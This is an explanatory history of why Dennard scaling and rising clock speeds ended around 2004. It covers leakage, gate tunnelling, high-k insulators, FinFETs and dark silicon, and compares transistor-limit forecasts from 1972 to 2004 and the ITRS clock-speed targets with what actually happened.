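Dennard and colleagues discuss several ways to deal with the heat, including liquid cooling through tiny grooves in the back of the chip. They also calculate that a modest reduction in voltage would keep power density constant. Over the two generations from 65 nm to 32 nm, this would let a manufacturer put four times as many processor cores on a chip without raising its total power. Each core would run about 32 percent faster, compared with about 100 percent faster under Dennard's original rules.

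Multicore chips depend on the same trade-off. In *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, a 2006 talk for the chip maker AMD, Naffziger compares one core with two that run at 85 percent of its voltage and 85 percent of its clock speed. He says the pair delivers about 1.7 times the performance for the same power. The two cores would use 2 × 0.85³, or 1.23 times the power, by CV²f alone, so his claim of equal power looks a little generous, though a lower voltage also reduces leakage.

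Naffziger adds that once the chip is at its minimum voltage, adding cores no longer improves performance. Two cores then have to run at half the clock speed to stay within the power limit, and together they do no more work than the single core did. Programs also have parts that only one core at a time can run. If such parts make up 10 percent of a program, eight cores run it only about 4.7 times as fast as one core.

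### Cooling below room temperature

The limit on subthreshold leakage comes from kT/q, so the only way to change it in an ordinary transistor is to change the temperature, T. The minimum value of S falls from 74 mV at 100 °C to 44 mV at −50 °C, so the threshold and supply voltages could both fall by about 40 percent without increasing leakage. Cooling also lets electrons move more easily through the silicon and lowers the resistance of the wires.

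Cooling alone does not give an ordinary chip the full benefit, because its threshold voltage rises as the temperature falls. The manufacturer has to redesign the transistor for the cold. The IBM group did this for test circuits of the 65 nm generation. At −50 °C, these circuits used about 40 percent as much energy per switching event as standard circuits running at the same speed at 100 °C. In simulations, Taur found that a transistor with a 10 nm channel could run on 0.5 volts at 100 kelvin (−173 °C).

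Thermodynamics fixes the ratio between voltage and temperature, so constant-field scaling could have continued for longer if the operating temperature had fallen along with the transistor's dimensions. Mainframe makers have used refrigeration to a limited extent, but Dennard and colleagues note that it never found broad application. Refrigeration also needs power and is impractical in a phone.

### Gate tunnelling and high-k insulators

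The oxide under the gate also has to get thinner in each generation, or the drain gains too much control over the channel. The oxide is a barrier that electrons lack the energy to climb. But in quantum mechanics an electron behaves like a wave spread over a small region. If the oxide is only a few atoms thick, the wave extends through it, and the electron has some chance of appearing on the other side. The resulting current, called gate tunnelling, rises exponentially as the oxide gets thinner.

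Unlike subthreshold leakage, gate tunnelling current flows mainly through transistors that are on, because they have a layer of electrons just under the oxide, and lowering the supply voltage does little to reduce it. Taur estimates that the gates on a chip cover about 0.1 square centimetres in total and that a designer can accept about 10 amps per square centimetre, or 1 amp for the chip. From this he calculates a minimum oxide thickness of 1.0 to 1.5 nm. Dynamic memory chips need thicker oxides because they have to hold a small charge for a long time.

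The industry reached this limit almost immediately. Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007) describe in *The High-k Solution* how Intel thinned its oxide to 1.2 nm, about five atoms, for its 90 nm generation in 2003. Gate leakage had become noticeable in the chips of 2001 and grew about a hundredfold within two years. Intel kept the oxide at 1.2 nm in the next generation, at 65 nm.

Unlike the 60 mV rule, this limit depended on the insulator's material. The gate's control of the channel depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to k/t, where t is the insulator's thickness and k is its dielectric constant, a measure of how much charge a given voltage can draw. According to Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research*, k is 3.9 for silicon dioxide and higher for compounds such as hafnium dioxide. An insulator with six times the k can be six times as thick and give the gate the same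 control, with far fewer electrons tunneling through it. Physics Today's *semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* quotes an estimate that the new hafnium-based insulator's k was six to eight times that of silicon dioxide.

Intel began looking for a replacement insulator in the mid-1990s and took about a decade to find one that worked. For the first two years, every candidate performed badly because charge got stuck in small gaps at the insulator's surface. Engineers solved this by building up the layer one sheet of atoms at a time. The resulting transistors needed too much voltage to turn on, and their electrons moved slowly because vibrations in the new insulator scattered them. Intel traced both problems to the silicon gate and replaced it with metal, which has hundreds of times more electrons and screens out the vibrations. Each of the two types of transistor needed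 a different metal. Intel began producing the new chips, on a 45 nm process, in 2007.

Bohr and colleagues report that the new materials reduced gate leakage more than tenfold. All of them worked at Intel and had reason to celebrate the result, but they acknowledge that subthreshold leakage remained a separate problem. For many years, they write, each new generation had raised the current through a transistor by about 30 percent while roughly tripling subthreshold leakage. The better gate gave a one-time improvement, allowing designers to have either 25 percent more current at the same leakage or less than a fifth of the leakage at the same current.

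High-k insulators have their own limit. Quantum effects keep electrons in the channel slightly away from the insulator, and that distance weakens the gate's control just as a thicker oxide would. In one design that Dennard and colleagues simulated, the insulator was equivalent to 0.5 nm of oxide and the electrons' position added the equivalent of another 0.45 nm, so a better insulator could have reduced only about half of the total effective thickness.

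### Junction leakage

Dennard's rules raise the doping by a factor of κ in each generation, which keeps the depletion regions short. The heavy doping also makes the electric field where the channel meets the drain so strong that electrons can tunnel from the channel side into the drain. Engineers call this band-to-band tunnelling, or junction leakage.

Taur estimates the field at 1.7 million volts per centimetre in a design with a 25 nm channel and a 1-volt supply. The leakage at that field would be about 1 amp per square centimetre, a tenth of what he allows for the gate, and it would flow only through a narrow strip, so he did not expect it to be a major part of the total. However, it limits how far designers can use heavier doping to stop the drain from interfering with the channel. Taur's own design relies on extra doping near the source and drain, and adding much more would make this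 leakage too large. Transistors with a thin, lightly doped body mostly avoid the problem, because they do not need heavy doping to control the channel.

### FinFETs

In a flat transistor, the gate acts on the channel only from above. The silicon underneath also influences the channel, and according to Intel's *revolutionary 22nm transistor technology presentation*, this makes the transistor turn off less sharply. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Intel introduced its version, the tri-gate transistor, with the 22 nm generation.

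Because so much of the channel is close to the gate, m falls almost to 1. Jan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2012) report that Intel's FinFETs needed less than 65 mV for each tenfold change in current, compared with the 80 mV that Taur thought reasonable for a flat design. A flat transistor with a 0.2-volt threshold and an S of 80 mV cuts its current by a factor of about 300 when it turns off. At 65 mV, a threshold of about 0.16 volts gives the same reduction, so the supply voltage can fall too. Real World Tech's *Intel’s 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors* reports that the FinFETs were 18 percent faster than Intel's previous flat transistors at 1 volt and 37 percent faster at 0.7 volts. A sharper turn-off would be expected to help more at 0.7 volts, because the threshold matters most when the supply voltage is close to it.

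FinFETs made supply voltages below Taur's 1.0 volts more practical for fast chips. They could not restart Dennard scaling, because the subthreshold swing S cannot fall below 60 mV per decade of current at room temperature, and Intel's first version was already within 5 mV of that limit. The steeper slope gave a one-time gain of a few hundredths of a volt, whereas Dennard's rules require a 30 percent cut in voltage every generation.

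### Several thresholds on one chip

Only some transistors on a chip need to be fast, because the few chains of logic gates that take longest to settle limit the clock speed. Taur suggested using low-threshold transistors in those chains and high-threshold ones everywhere else, including in the memory, so that a small part of the chip leaks heavily and the rest leaks very little.

For Intel's 22 nm process, Semiconductor Digest's *Intel’s 22nm trigates for SoCs* gives a leakage of 100 nanoamps per micrometre of width for the fast transistors and less than 50 picoamps for the low-power ones, a ratio of more than 2,000. If this came only from a difference in threshold voltage, at 65 mV per factor of ten, the thresholds would differ by about 0.21 volts. Making both kinds of transistor complicates the manufacturing process, and the transistors on the slowest paths still have to be low-threshold.

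Designers can also cut the power to an idle block of the chip, which would otherwise keep leaking. Horowitz and colleagues consider a machine that works only 1 percent of the time and cannot cut its power. To keep leakage in proportion to so little switching, its designers would have to raise the threshold voltage by about 0.16 volts. They would then need a higher supply voltage to keep its speed, and each operation would use roughly twice the energy.

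A third option is to adjust thresholds after manufacture by applying a voltage to the silicon beneath the transistors. In 2005 chips, this shifted the threshold by less than 0.1 volts and changed leakage by less than a factor of five, enough to correct some manufacturing variation but not to lower the floor.

### Dark silicon

A designer who has more transistors than the power budget can run may leave some of them off. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect, defined dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits.

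In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues estimated how large that fraction would become. They used power and performance measurements of 152 processors to work out the best core a designer could build for any given power or area. They then projected these cores from the 45 nm generation to 8 nm, using both the industry roadmap and a more conservative forecast. The cores on each chip had a fixed budget of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres. For each generation and each of twelve parallel programs, the researchers added cores until the chip ran out of power or area, or until more cores brought too little extra speed.

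Under the roadmap's forecast, 21 percent of the chip would have to stay unpowered at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. The average program would run 7.9 times faster at 8 nm than on a four-core chip at 45 nm, although five doublings of the transistor count might have suggested 32 times. Under the conservative forecast, it would run only about 3.5 times faster.

These figures depend heavily on the forecasts used to calculate them. Under the roadmap's forecasts, a 3.06 GHz core from the 45 nm generation would have reached 11.78 GHz at 8 nm in 2024, but the fastest desktop chips peak at around 6 GHz. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that few people thought the roadmap's power savings likely. The dark area in their results also includes space left empty because a program could not use more cores, so some of it is due to the difficulty of parallel programming rather than heat.

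Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, argued that cores don't have to go dark. The formula for power gives their view some support. Suppose the power budget covers only half of a chip's cores at full voltage and clock speed. Switching off the other half gives half of the chip's potential output. Running all the cores at 80 percent of the voltage and clock speed instead reduces switching power to 0.8³, or 51 percent of the maximum, and a program that divides up perfectly gets 80 percent of the potential output. Running every core more slowly is therefore better as long as the voltage can still fall.

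If the supply voltage is already at its minimum, a chip can lower its clock speed but not its voltage. Running all the cores at half speed then uses about as much switching power as running half of them at full speed and does the same amount of work, but it leaks more because every core is powered. Whether a chip should have dark areas therefore depends on how far its supply voltage is above the minimum set by leakage.

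## What physicists and engineers forecast between 1972 and 2004

More than thirty years before clock speeds stopped rising, physicists were calculating how small a MOSFET could be. Several identified the leakage that eventually kept supply voltages from falling, and in the last decade before clock speeds stalled, some predicted to within about one chip generation when it would matter. Others published limits on transistor size that manufacturers later passed.

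### The smallest possible transistor in 1972

The smallest transistors in production in 1972 had channels about 4 µm long. Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, calculated that the shortest physically possible channel was about a tenth of that length.

Shorter channels need heavier doping. Without it, the depletion regions around the source and drain meet under the gate, and current flows whatever the gate voltage is, a failure called punch-through. But a heavily doped transistor also needs a stronger electric field from the gate to turn it on, and the oxide breaks down at somewhat more than 6 million volts per centimetre. Hoeneisen and Mead allowed half of that field, which limited the doping and therefore how narrow a depletion region could be. They took the shortest workable channel to be twice this minimum width.

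With a 2-volt supply, the calculated channel is about 0.4 µm long under an oxide 140 ångströms thick. The smallest transistor in their calculations had a 0.15 µm channel and a 50-ångström (5 nm) oxide, and they thought a transistor with that oxide would need a supply of at least 0.7 volts. They considered no thinner oxide because they expected electrons to tunnel through it.

Hoeneisen and Mead also considered the random placement of impurity atoms in silicon, which makes their number vary between transistors of the same design. They wanted an 80 percent chance that, among a million transistors, none would have a turn-on or punch-through voltage more than about 20 percent off. They estimated that this required an average of about 170 impurity atoms in a cube half a channel length on each side, which is roughly what their smallest transistor contained. This random variation would therefore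 also have limited how small transistors could be if the oxide had not limited it first.

Hoeneisen and Mead concluded that a chip could hold up to about 30 million transistors per square centimetre. Transistor counts were doubling every year, so they expected the industry to reach that density within a decade. The doubling slowed to once every two years, and processors still had only tens of millions of transistors when Taur described them in 2002. Transistors also shrank past the size limits Hoeneisen and Mead had predicted. Dennard and colleagues put the gate lengths of the 90 nm generation at 50 to 70 nm, less than half the minimum they had thought possible, and Intel's oxide in that generation was 1.2 nm thick.

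The physics behind the 1972 limits was mostly sound. Hoeneisen and Mead said that they had chosen the maximum field arbitrarily, and Taur reports that thinner oxides turned out to be more reliable in strong fields. One volt across a 1.2 nm oxide would give a field of about 8 million volts per centimetre. Thin layers on either side of the oxide take up some of the voltage, so the real field is nearer 6 million, which is still twice what Hoeneisen and Mead allowed.

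Tunnelling set in as they expected, but designers came to accept far more of it. At the strongest field that Hoeneisen and Mead considered, a ten-billionth of an amp flowed through each square centimetre of oxide. Thirty years later Taur was willing to accept 10 amps, a hundred billion times as much. Because tunnelling grows exponentially as the oxide thins, accepting that much more current lowered the thickness limit only from 5 nm to between 1.0 and 1.5 nm.

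Hoeneisen and Mead also said that their limits applied only to flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide. Manufacturers eventually replaced the silicon dioxide with hafnium-based insulators, and then the flat transistors with FinFETs.

### Heat in the 1972 calculation

The same paper contains an early calculation of power density. Hoeneisen and Mead imagined a chip covered with inverters packed as tightly as possible, running on 2 volts and switching 10 million times a second. Each square centimetre would give off 0.71 watts if the inverters drew current only while switching, as in CMOS, and about 2,000 watts if one transistor in each inverter conducted all the time, as was common in 1972. They concluded that heat would limit the number of circuits on an ordinary chip of the day, but that with CMOS-like circuits it would limit only the frequency.

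They did not give a frequency, but one can be calculated from their figure. Power rises in proportion to frequency, so a square centimetre of these inverters would reach the 130 watts that a fan can remove at about 1.8 GHz. This is within a factor of about two of the 3.8 GHz at which the Pentium 4 stopped, but the agreement is partly luck. Most circuits on a real chip are idle in any given cycle, which reduces power, while the capacitance of the wires, which Hoeneisen and Mead left out, increases it.

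Their own estimate of the working speed was far lower, at 10 to 30 MHz, because of electromigration in the wires. In their example, a single aluminium line 0.41 µm wide and equally thick supplied a thousand inverters, and at 10 MHz the current reached the highest density they thought safe. If the same line supplied only a hundred inverters, the frequency could be ten times higher. The 10 MHz limit was therefore specific to that circuit layout, and processors were running at more than 100 MHz by 1992.

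Hoeneisen and Mead left out subthreshold leakage. They thought threshold voltages could fall to a few tenths of a volt, which is about where the decline stopped, but they based this limit on how precisely a manufacturer could control the threshold.

### The 1974 warning about leakage

Dennard and colleagues were the first in this series to point out that subthreshold leakage would not scale. In 1974 they showed that everything else about their small transistor followed the scaling rules, but they wrote that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They considered dividing the temperature by κ along with the voltages, which would have restored the scaling. But electrons move more easily in cold silicon, so the rule for the current would then have failed. They also wanted chips that worked at room temperature and above.

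The IBM group raised subthreshold leakage as a concern for dynamic memory. Each cell stores a bit as a small charge behind a transistor that is off, and if the transistor leaks, the charge drains away and the bit is lost. The group had set out to build memory, and Dennard had invented the one-transistor memory cell. The paper does not connect this leakage with heat in processors.

There was little reason to make that connection in 1974. Logic chips of the time drew current constantly, so a little more through the transistors that were off made no difference. Chips also had too few transistors for leakage to add up. Taur's 2002 estimate allowed a chip of 100 million transistors to leak about 3 amps in total. Divided among the 2,300 transistors of the Intel 4004, the same 3 amps would allow each one to leak more than a milliamp, and by that reckoning leakage would not have limited how low the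 threshold voltage could go.

To predict the 2005 limit from the 1974 remark, a forecaster also had to expect CMOS to replace the older circuits and transistor counts to grow by a factor of tens of thousands. The remark correctly gives the cause of the break and its exponential form, but not the point or date at which the break would occur. The IBM team did not describe the cause there as a limit on processors.

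### Barriers at 1 µm, 0.2 µm and 0.1 µm

Mohsen (1979) described the "smallest conceivable" n-channel transistor at a Caltech conference on chip design in January of that year. Transistors then had 2 µm channels and 700-ångström oxides, and ran on 5 volts. Mohsen expected punch-through and random variation in doping to limit the channel length to 0.2 µm, and tunnelling to limit the oxide thickness to about 70 ångströms. These limits are close to the 1972 figures, and manufacturers passed them too. Critchlow reported in 1999 that 1.8-volt chips with channels shorter than 0.15 µm and oxides of about 40 ångströms were in early production.

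Mohsen also gave a minimum supply voltage of 0.5 volts. He derived it from the thermal voltage kT/q, because changing the current by several orders of magnitude takes a swing of roughly twenty times that voltage. He was applying the physics of subthreshold leakage to the supply voltage five years after the IBM paper. In fast processors, the supply voltage stopped falling at about twice his figure. Mohsen required only that a single transistor turn on and off, whereas a processor designer also has to limit the combined leakage of a hundred million transistors and keep them fast.

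Engineers worked around punch-through and doping variation by placing the impurities more precisely. Ion implantation let them put heavy doping only where it was needed, and Taur calculates that the best arrangement, with extra doping near the source and drain, nearly halves the shortest usable channel. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues still listed doping variation among the industry's main difficulties.

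In the 1980s, engineers met another barrier at about 1 to 1.5 µm, which Critchlow attributes to keeping the supply at 5 volts. At that voltage, the field in a short channel gives some electrons near the drain enough energy to damage the transistor. Engineers call these hot electrons. To weaken the field, they added a lightly doped section to the drain, which spreads the voltage over a longer distance. Critchlow's group at IBM developed one version, and such designs postponed the move to lower voltages until channels reached about 0.6 µm.

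When Dennard spoke in 1972, many engineers also regarded an oxide thickness of 1000 ångströms as near the practical minimum. They doubted that anyone could make a thinner film uniform and free of defects, but they had no calculation to support this, and the industry learned to do it. Taur calls it amazing that silicon dioxide got down to a few atomic layers, with only tunnelling stopping it from getting thinner.

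Transistors continued to shrink past the forecast barrier at 0.1 µm. According to the Computer History Museum's *1974*, a page on the history of scaling, manufacturers had taken features below 0.1 µm by 2006 and could build chips such as the PlayStation 3's Cell processor, which has 234 million transistors. But below 0.1 µm, supply voltage and clock speed no longer scaled with the transistor's dimensions.

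### Leakage forecasts from 1995 to 2002

In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) gave chip makers guidelines for the next ten years. They assumed that the industry would keep to its three-year cycle, and they covered scaling from a 0.25 µm channel at 2.5 volts to one below 0.1 µm at 1 volt. Three of the usual 30 percent reductions, one every three years, would shrink the channel from 0.25 µm to about 0.09 µm by around 2004.

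They described two ways of getting there. If manufacturers gave up some speed to save power, voltages would fall almost as Dennard's original rules prescribed. If they chose the highest speed, power density would rise fourfold. Either way, lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply would cause a "substantial rise in standby power", the power a chip uses when idle.

Davari and colleagues wrote that designers would have to sacrifice some performance or change their methods, so one later reader was a little too relaxed in summarising their paper as expecting leakage to remain fairly unproblematic until 2004. The date also means little, because 2004 is roughly where their ten-year guidelines ended, and they did not single it out as the year scaling would fail. The rest of the forecast is impressive. They named leakage as the cause and put 1 volt at the bottom of the range, about where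 the supply voltage of fast processors stopped falling.

Three years later, Intel's own technical journal published a more definite forecast about the transistor itself. *MOS Scaling* (1998) put the limit of the silicon dioxide insulator at an electrical thickness of 2.3 nm, below which tunnelling would make the leakage too large. It predicted that transistors would reach their limits in the 0.13 µm generation, in production in 2002. The cause, thickness and date were all nearly right. Intel thinned its oxide once more for the 90 nm generation in 2003 and then stopped.

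The electrical thickness includes the gap between the electrons and the oxide, and a thin layer of the gate that also acts as an insulator. Measured this way, Taur's limit is 1.5 to 2.0 nm, slightly below the figure in *MOS Scaling*. The 1998 and 2002 figures again differ mostly because of how much leakage engineers would accept. *MOS Scaling* also made its forecast conditional on nobody finding a better transistor. Hafnium-based insulators made a better one possible in 2007 and removed the limit on the oxide, but by then clock speeds had levelled off.

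Critchlow was less definite. In 1999 he wrote that threshold voltages did not scale well below about 1.5 volts and that silicon would eventually give diminishing returns, but that it was not clear when. He pointed out that people had always found ways to remove or work around limitations. Circuit designers were learning to tolerate more leakage, and they could lower thresholds further than engineers had thought practical a few years earlier. Devices had already shrunk past every size limit proposed in the 1970s, so he had good reason to doubt the next one.

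By 2000 leakage was an ordinary topic in circuit design. In *Dual-Threshold Voltage Techniques for Low-Power Digital Circuits*, Kao and Chandrakasan (2000) assumed that subthreshold leakage would make up a growing share of total power and examined how to combine low-threshold and high-threshold transistors in the same circuit.

Taur's 2002 forecast gives the most complete account of why Dennard scaling ended. He expected both standby power and switching power to rise steeply below 100 nm, once the threshold and supply voltages could go no lower. He thought expensive cooling would be necessary "very soon" without a breakthrough in power management. He also expected ordinary flat transistors at room temperature, even with the best doping, to shrink no further than a channel length of about 20 nm.

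Hoeneisen and Mead had already calculated that a channel could not be shorter than about 0.02 µm, the same length as Taur's 20 nm. Even with no voltage applied, the depletion regions at the source and drain would each be at least half that wide. They treated this as a theoretical minimum and expected practical transistors to stop at about 0.15 µm. The match is partly a coincidence, because Taur derived his figure from the control that the gate needs over the channel.

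### Two forecasts about clock speed

None of these forecasts was about clock speed as such. Two others were, and they reached the subject from opposite directions.

*Clock Rate versus IPC* (Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues, 2000) argued that clock rates could not keep rising by 50 percent a year and that growth would soon slow to between 12 and 17 percent. It estimated the FO4 delay, the standard inverter delay used to measure clock cycles, as 360 picoseconds times the gate length in micrometres. By that estimate the delay falls from 90 picoseconds at 250 nm to 12.6 at 35 nm, making the inverter about seven times faster. Designers had also been putting less logic in each cycle, which helped shorten Intel's clock period from 53 FO4 delays in 1992 to 15 in 2000.

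Agarwal and colleagues thought this second source of speed was nearly exhausted. A 64-bit addition alone takes about 5.5 FO4, and the circuits that hold results between pipeline stages add further delay, so they expected even a cycle of 8 FO4 to be difficult. For 35 nm chips, which the roadmap placed in 2014, they calculated clock speeds of 4.96 GHz with a 16 FO4 cycle and 9.92 GHz with an 8 FO4 cycle. Reaching those speeds from 0.69 GHz in 1997 would require growth of about 12 and 17 percent a year, respectively.

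Wires would make matters worse, because over the same generations the time for a signal to cross a 5-millimetre wire would rise from 170 to 390 picoseconds, while gates became seven times faster. In a 35 nm chip with an 8 FO4 clock cycle, a signal could reach less than 0.4 percent of the chip's area in one cycle. A processor with a fast clock therefore has less data within reach in each cycle and completes fewer instructions per cycle. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a processor running standard test programs under different trade-offs between clock speed and the size of its internal memories. In the best case, performance grew 12.5 percent a year, or 7.4 times in seventeen years, compared with 1,720 times at the 1990s rate of 55 percent a year.

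They correctly predicted, four years ahead, that growth would slow sharply, but they underestimated the slowdown. Clock speed rose by less than 2 percent a year between the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz in 2004 and the 5.6 GHz peak of a desktop chip in 2026. They also identified the wrong limit, because they derived their clock speeds from the delays of gates and wires. A 3.8 GHz clock has a period of 263 picoseconds, which is between 10 and 15 FO4 by their formula for 50 to 70 nm gates. Heat therefore stopped the Pentium 4 before it reached the minimum period they had set.

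In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, a February talk to chip designers, Gelsinger (2001), a senior figure at Intel, considered the heat that future chips would produce. He extended the trends of the previous thirty years to 2008. Every two years, transistor counts and clock speeds would double and chip area would grow 14 percent, while supply voltage would fall only slightly. He concluded that the resulting power would be "prohibitively large for any practical application", and that "business as usual" was over.

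Under his assumptions, voltage falls by 15 percent and the clock doubles every two years, so power density about doubles. Because the chip also grows, total power rises to about 2.3 times its previous value. Three such steps would raise the power of a high-end processor from 50–100 watts in 2002 to roughly 600–1,200 watts in 2008, far more than a fan can remove.

Gelsinger recommended much of what the industry later did. Fred Pollack, also of Intel, had observed that a new processor design on the same manufacturing process delivers about 1.4 times the performance for twice the area. Two copies of a simpler processor nearly double the performance on programs that can use both. Gelsinger therefore proposed putting several processors on one chip, though he thought this would suit servers best. He also proposed special-purpose circuits, a way for one processor to work on two tasks in turn, and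 larger on-chip memories, which use about a tenth of the power of logic. Three years later Intel cancelled Tejas and moved its whole line to dual-core chips.

Yet he ended by predicting that the microprocessor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The transistor count was about right, but the clock speed was at least three times too high even for 2026. The industry roadmap gave 1.7 GHz for 2001, and doubling that every two years leads to about 38 GHz in 2010, so his clock speed forecast was only a little below the trend he had just said could not continue.

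Gelsinger's talk suggests that he trusted the trend in clock speed, despite having a physical argument against it, because he had underestimated it once before. In 1989 he and his colleagues at Intel had forecast that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at more than 250 MHz. The forecast seemed bold, but it was far too low on speed because clock speeds rose 50-fold in the 1990s. Gelsinger attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to processor design.

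### How the forecasts compare

The predicted size limits proved wrong because each depended on something engineers could change, such as the field the oxide had to withstand, the placement of impurities or the amount of tunnelling a designer would accept. The limit on the threshold voltage depends on temperature, which the maker of a desktop computer can hardly change, and the forecasts based on it proved right. Anyone who knew this physics in the 1990s had some reason to take the leakage warnings more seriously than the older warnings about size.

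Forecasts were also more accurate when they were closer to existing technology. The accurate leakage forecasts looked ten years ahead or less, while the failed size limits applied to transistors ten to thirty times smaller than those in production. The forecasts were weakest on dates throughout. Only *MOS Scaling* gave a specific year that was nearly right, and Hoeneisen and Mead's date was off by about twenty years.

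| Forecast | Cause | Point | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Oxide breakdown, punch-through | 0.15 to 0.4 µm channel, 5 nm oxide | Within a decade | Passed: stronger fields and more tunnelling proved acceptable |
| Dennard and colleagues, 1974 | Subthreshold leakage, in memory chips | None | None | Right cause; it limited processors about thirty years later |
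| Mohsen, 1979 | Punch-through, doping variation, tunnelling | 0.2 µm channel, 7 nm oxide, 0.5 V supply | None | Size limits passed through better doping; supply stopped falling at about 1 V |
| Hot electrons, 1980s, as told by Critchlow | Strong field near the drain at 5 V | 1 to 1.5 µm channel | None | Passed with a gentler drain, then a lower voltage |
| Davari and colleagues, 1995 | Leakage from lower thresholds | Below 0.1 µm, at 1 V | About 2004, the end of their guidelines | Right on cause and point |
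| *MOS Scaling*, 1998 | Gate tunnelling | 2.3 nm electrical thickness, 0.13 µm generation | 2002 | Oxide stopped thinning in 2003, one generation later; new insulator in 2007 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2000 | Pipelines and wires | 8 to 16 FO4 per cycle | Soon | Clock growth fell further than forecast, because of heat |
| Gelsinger, 2001, on power | Heat | None | Before 2008 | Right; Intel changed course in 2004 |
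| Gelsinger, 2001, on clock speed | Trend continues | 20 to 30 GHz | 2010 | Wrong: about 6 GHz in 2026 |
| Taur, 2002 | Leakage and heat | Below 100 nm; 0.2 V threshold, 1 V supply | Very soon | Right on cause and point |

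## The industry roadmap, and whether the break was foreseen

The forecasts so far came from individual researchers, but the chip industry also published a joint one, the ITRS, in which it overestimated clock speeds for the 2010s several times over. The ITRS began in 1992, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, organised a fifteen-year national roadmap. Engineers revised it in 1994 and 1997. In April 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the enlarged group published a new edition in odd years and an update in even ones.

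A chip factory buys lenses, chemicals and test machines from many suppliers, who need to know years ahead what the next generation of chips will require. According to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts volunteered for that year's edition, more than half of them from chip makers. Their tables covered topics ranging from transistor gate length to the cost of each pin on a chip's package.

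### Targets and red bricks

The 2001 edition described its numbers as "targets" that new technology would have to meet. The editors started by asking what the industry would need to develop to stay on Moore's law and its other trends. A central committee first drew up the main tables, partly on the assumption that the industry should keep its historical pace, and specialist groups then worked out the details. The editors wanted the main tables to counter the groups' tendency to become conservative, so the numbers deliberately leaned towards optimism.

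Yet the foreword to the same document describes it as predicting the industry's main trends. Kahng, who chaired the design group in 2001, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. Some readers took the targets as forecasts. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart that accompanies Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, combines historical clock speeds for 1976 to 1999 with the roadmap's targets for 2001 to 2016, and its source note calls both "data".

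The editors coloured the cells of their tables to show how confident they were. White meant that manufacturers knew how to reach a value and were refining the method, yellow that they knew how, and red that nobody knew how. Engineers called the mass of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The editors warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as certain, whatever its colour.

They also noted that a red cell could mean the industry expected to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, but didn't yet trust any proposed method. It could also mean the industry expected never to reach the value, because a workaround would make it irrelevant or because progress would end. A reader couldn't tell from the colour which was meant.

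In 1999 the editors warned that the wall might block further scaling by 2005, at features of about 100 nm. In 2001 they revised the date to as early as 2003. *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (Robertson, 2001) quotes Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a deputy leader of the roadmap, as saying that the industry had removed a few of the red problems since 1999 but that most remained. The groups had postponed some of them by a year or more.

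The warning was right about the date but mostly concerned a different trend. The editors feared that transistors might stop shrinking, but transistors continued to shrink well past 100 nm, while clock speeds stopped rising at about that time. Engineers solved many of the problems marked by red cells. The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001) calls for metal gates by about 2007 and, for low-power chips, a better insulator by about 2005. Intel put both into production in 2007.

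### The clock-speed targets

The 1999 edition's targets come from Robertson's article, and the 2001 edition's come from its own table. The 2007 edition starts at 4.7 GHz and allows growth of about 8 percent a year, and the later figures in its column are calculated from that rate. The last column uses the 2.1 GHz that Robertson reported chip makers were reaching in 2001, the Pentium 4's top speed of 3.8 GHz, and the 6.2 GHz peak of Intel's fastest desktop chip years later. All figures are in gigahertz.

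| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Actual chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | | about 2.1 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | | |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 4.7 | under 6.2 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 5.9 | under 6.2 |
| 2013 | | 19.3 | 7.5 | under 6.2 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 9.4 | under 6.2 |

The roadmap's 1999 target for 2005 was 9 percent too high, and its 2001 target for the same year was 36 percent too high. The engineers had seen transistors shrink unusually fast in those years and built the new pace into their tables. When the 1999 edition came out, Paolo Gargini, who led the roadmap, told Semiconductor Digest that the years since 1995 had been exceptional and that the pace was unlikely to be completely sustainable. A year later the editors revised their main tables to reflect what the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics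 & Glossary* (2000) called the "current rapid pace of advancement".

The 2001 edition went further and forecast that the gates in fast processors would be 32 nm long in 2005, down from 65 nm in the 1999 edition. For 2004 it forecast 37 nm, but the gates of the 90 nm generation, which the roadmap placed in that year, turned out to be 50 to 70 nm long.

The clock targets depended directly on these shorter gates. Kahng lists a transistor's basic delay for each year, from which the FO4 delay can be calculated. The target clock period is 26 FO4 delays for 2001, 20 for 2003 and about 16 for every listed year from 2005 to 2016. From 2005, the target clock speed therefore rises roughly in proportion to transistor speed.

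The transistor speeds were themselves extrapolated from a historical trend of about 17 percent improvement each year. Kahng describes continuing that trend as a "constraint" on the device group, which had to choose the other properties of its transistors to satisfy it. The target of 28.8 GHz for 2016 therefore extended this one trend, and the calculation did not account for heat.

### Why the roadmap gave up doubling

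Until 2000 the roadmap's engineers assumed that clock speed would double with each generation. They dropped this assumption in the 2001 edition because they estimated that half of the doubling had come from putting less logic in each cycle through pipelining, which was close to its practical limit.

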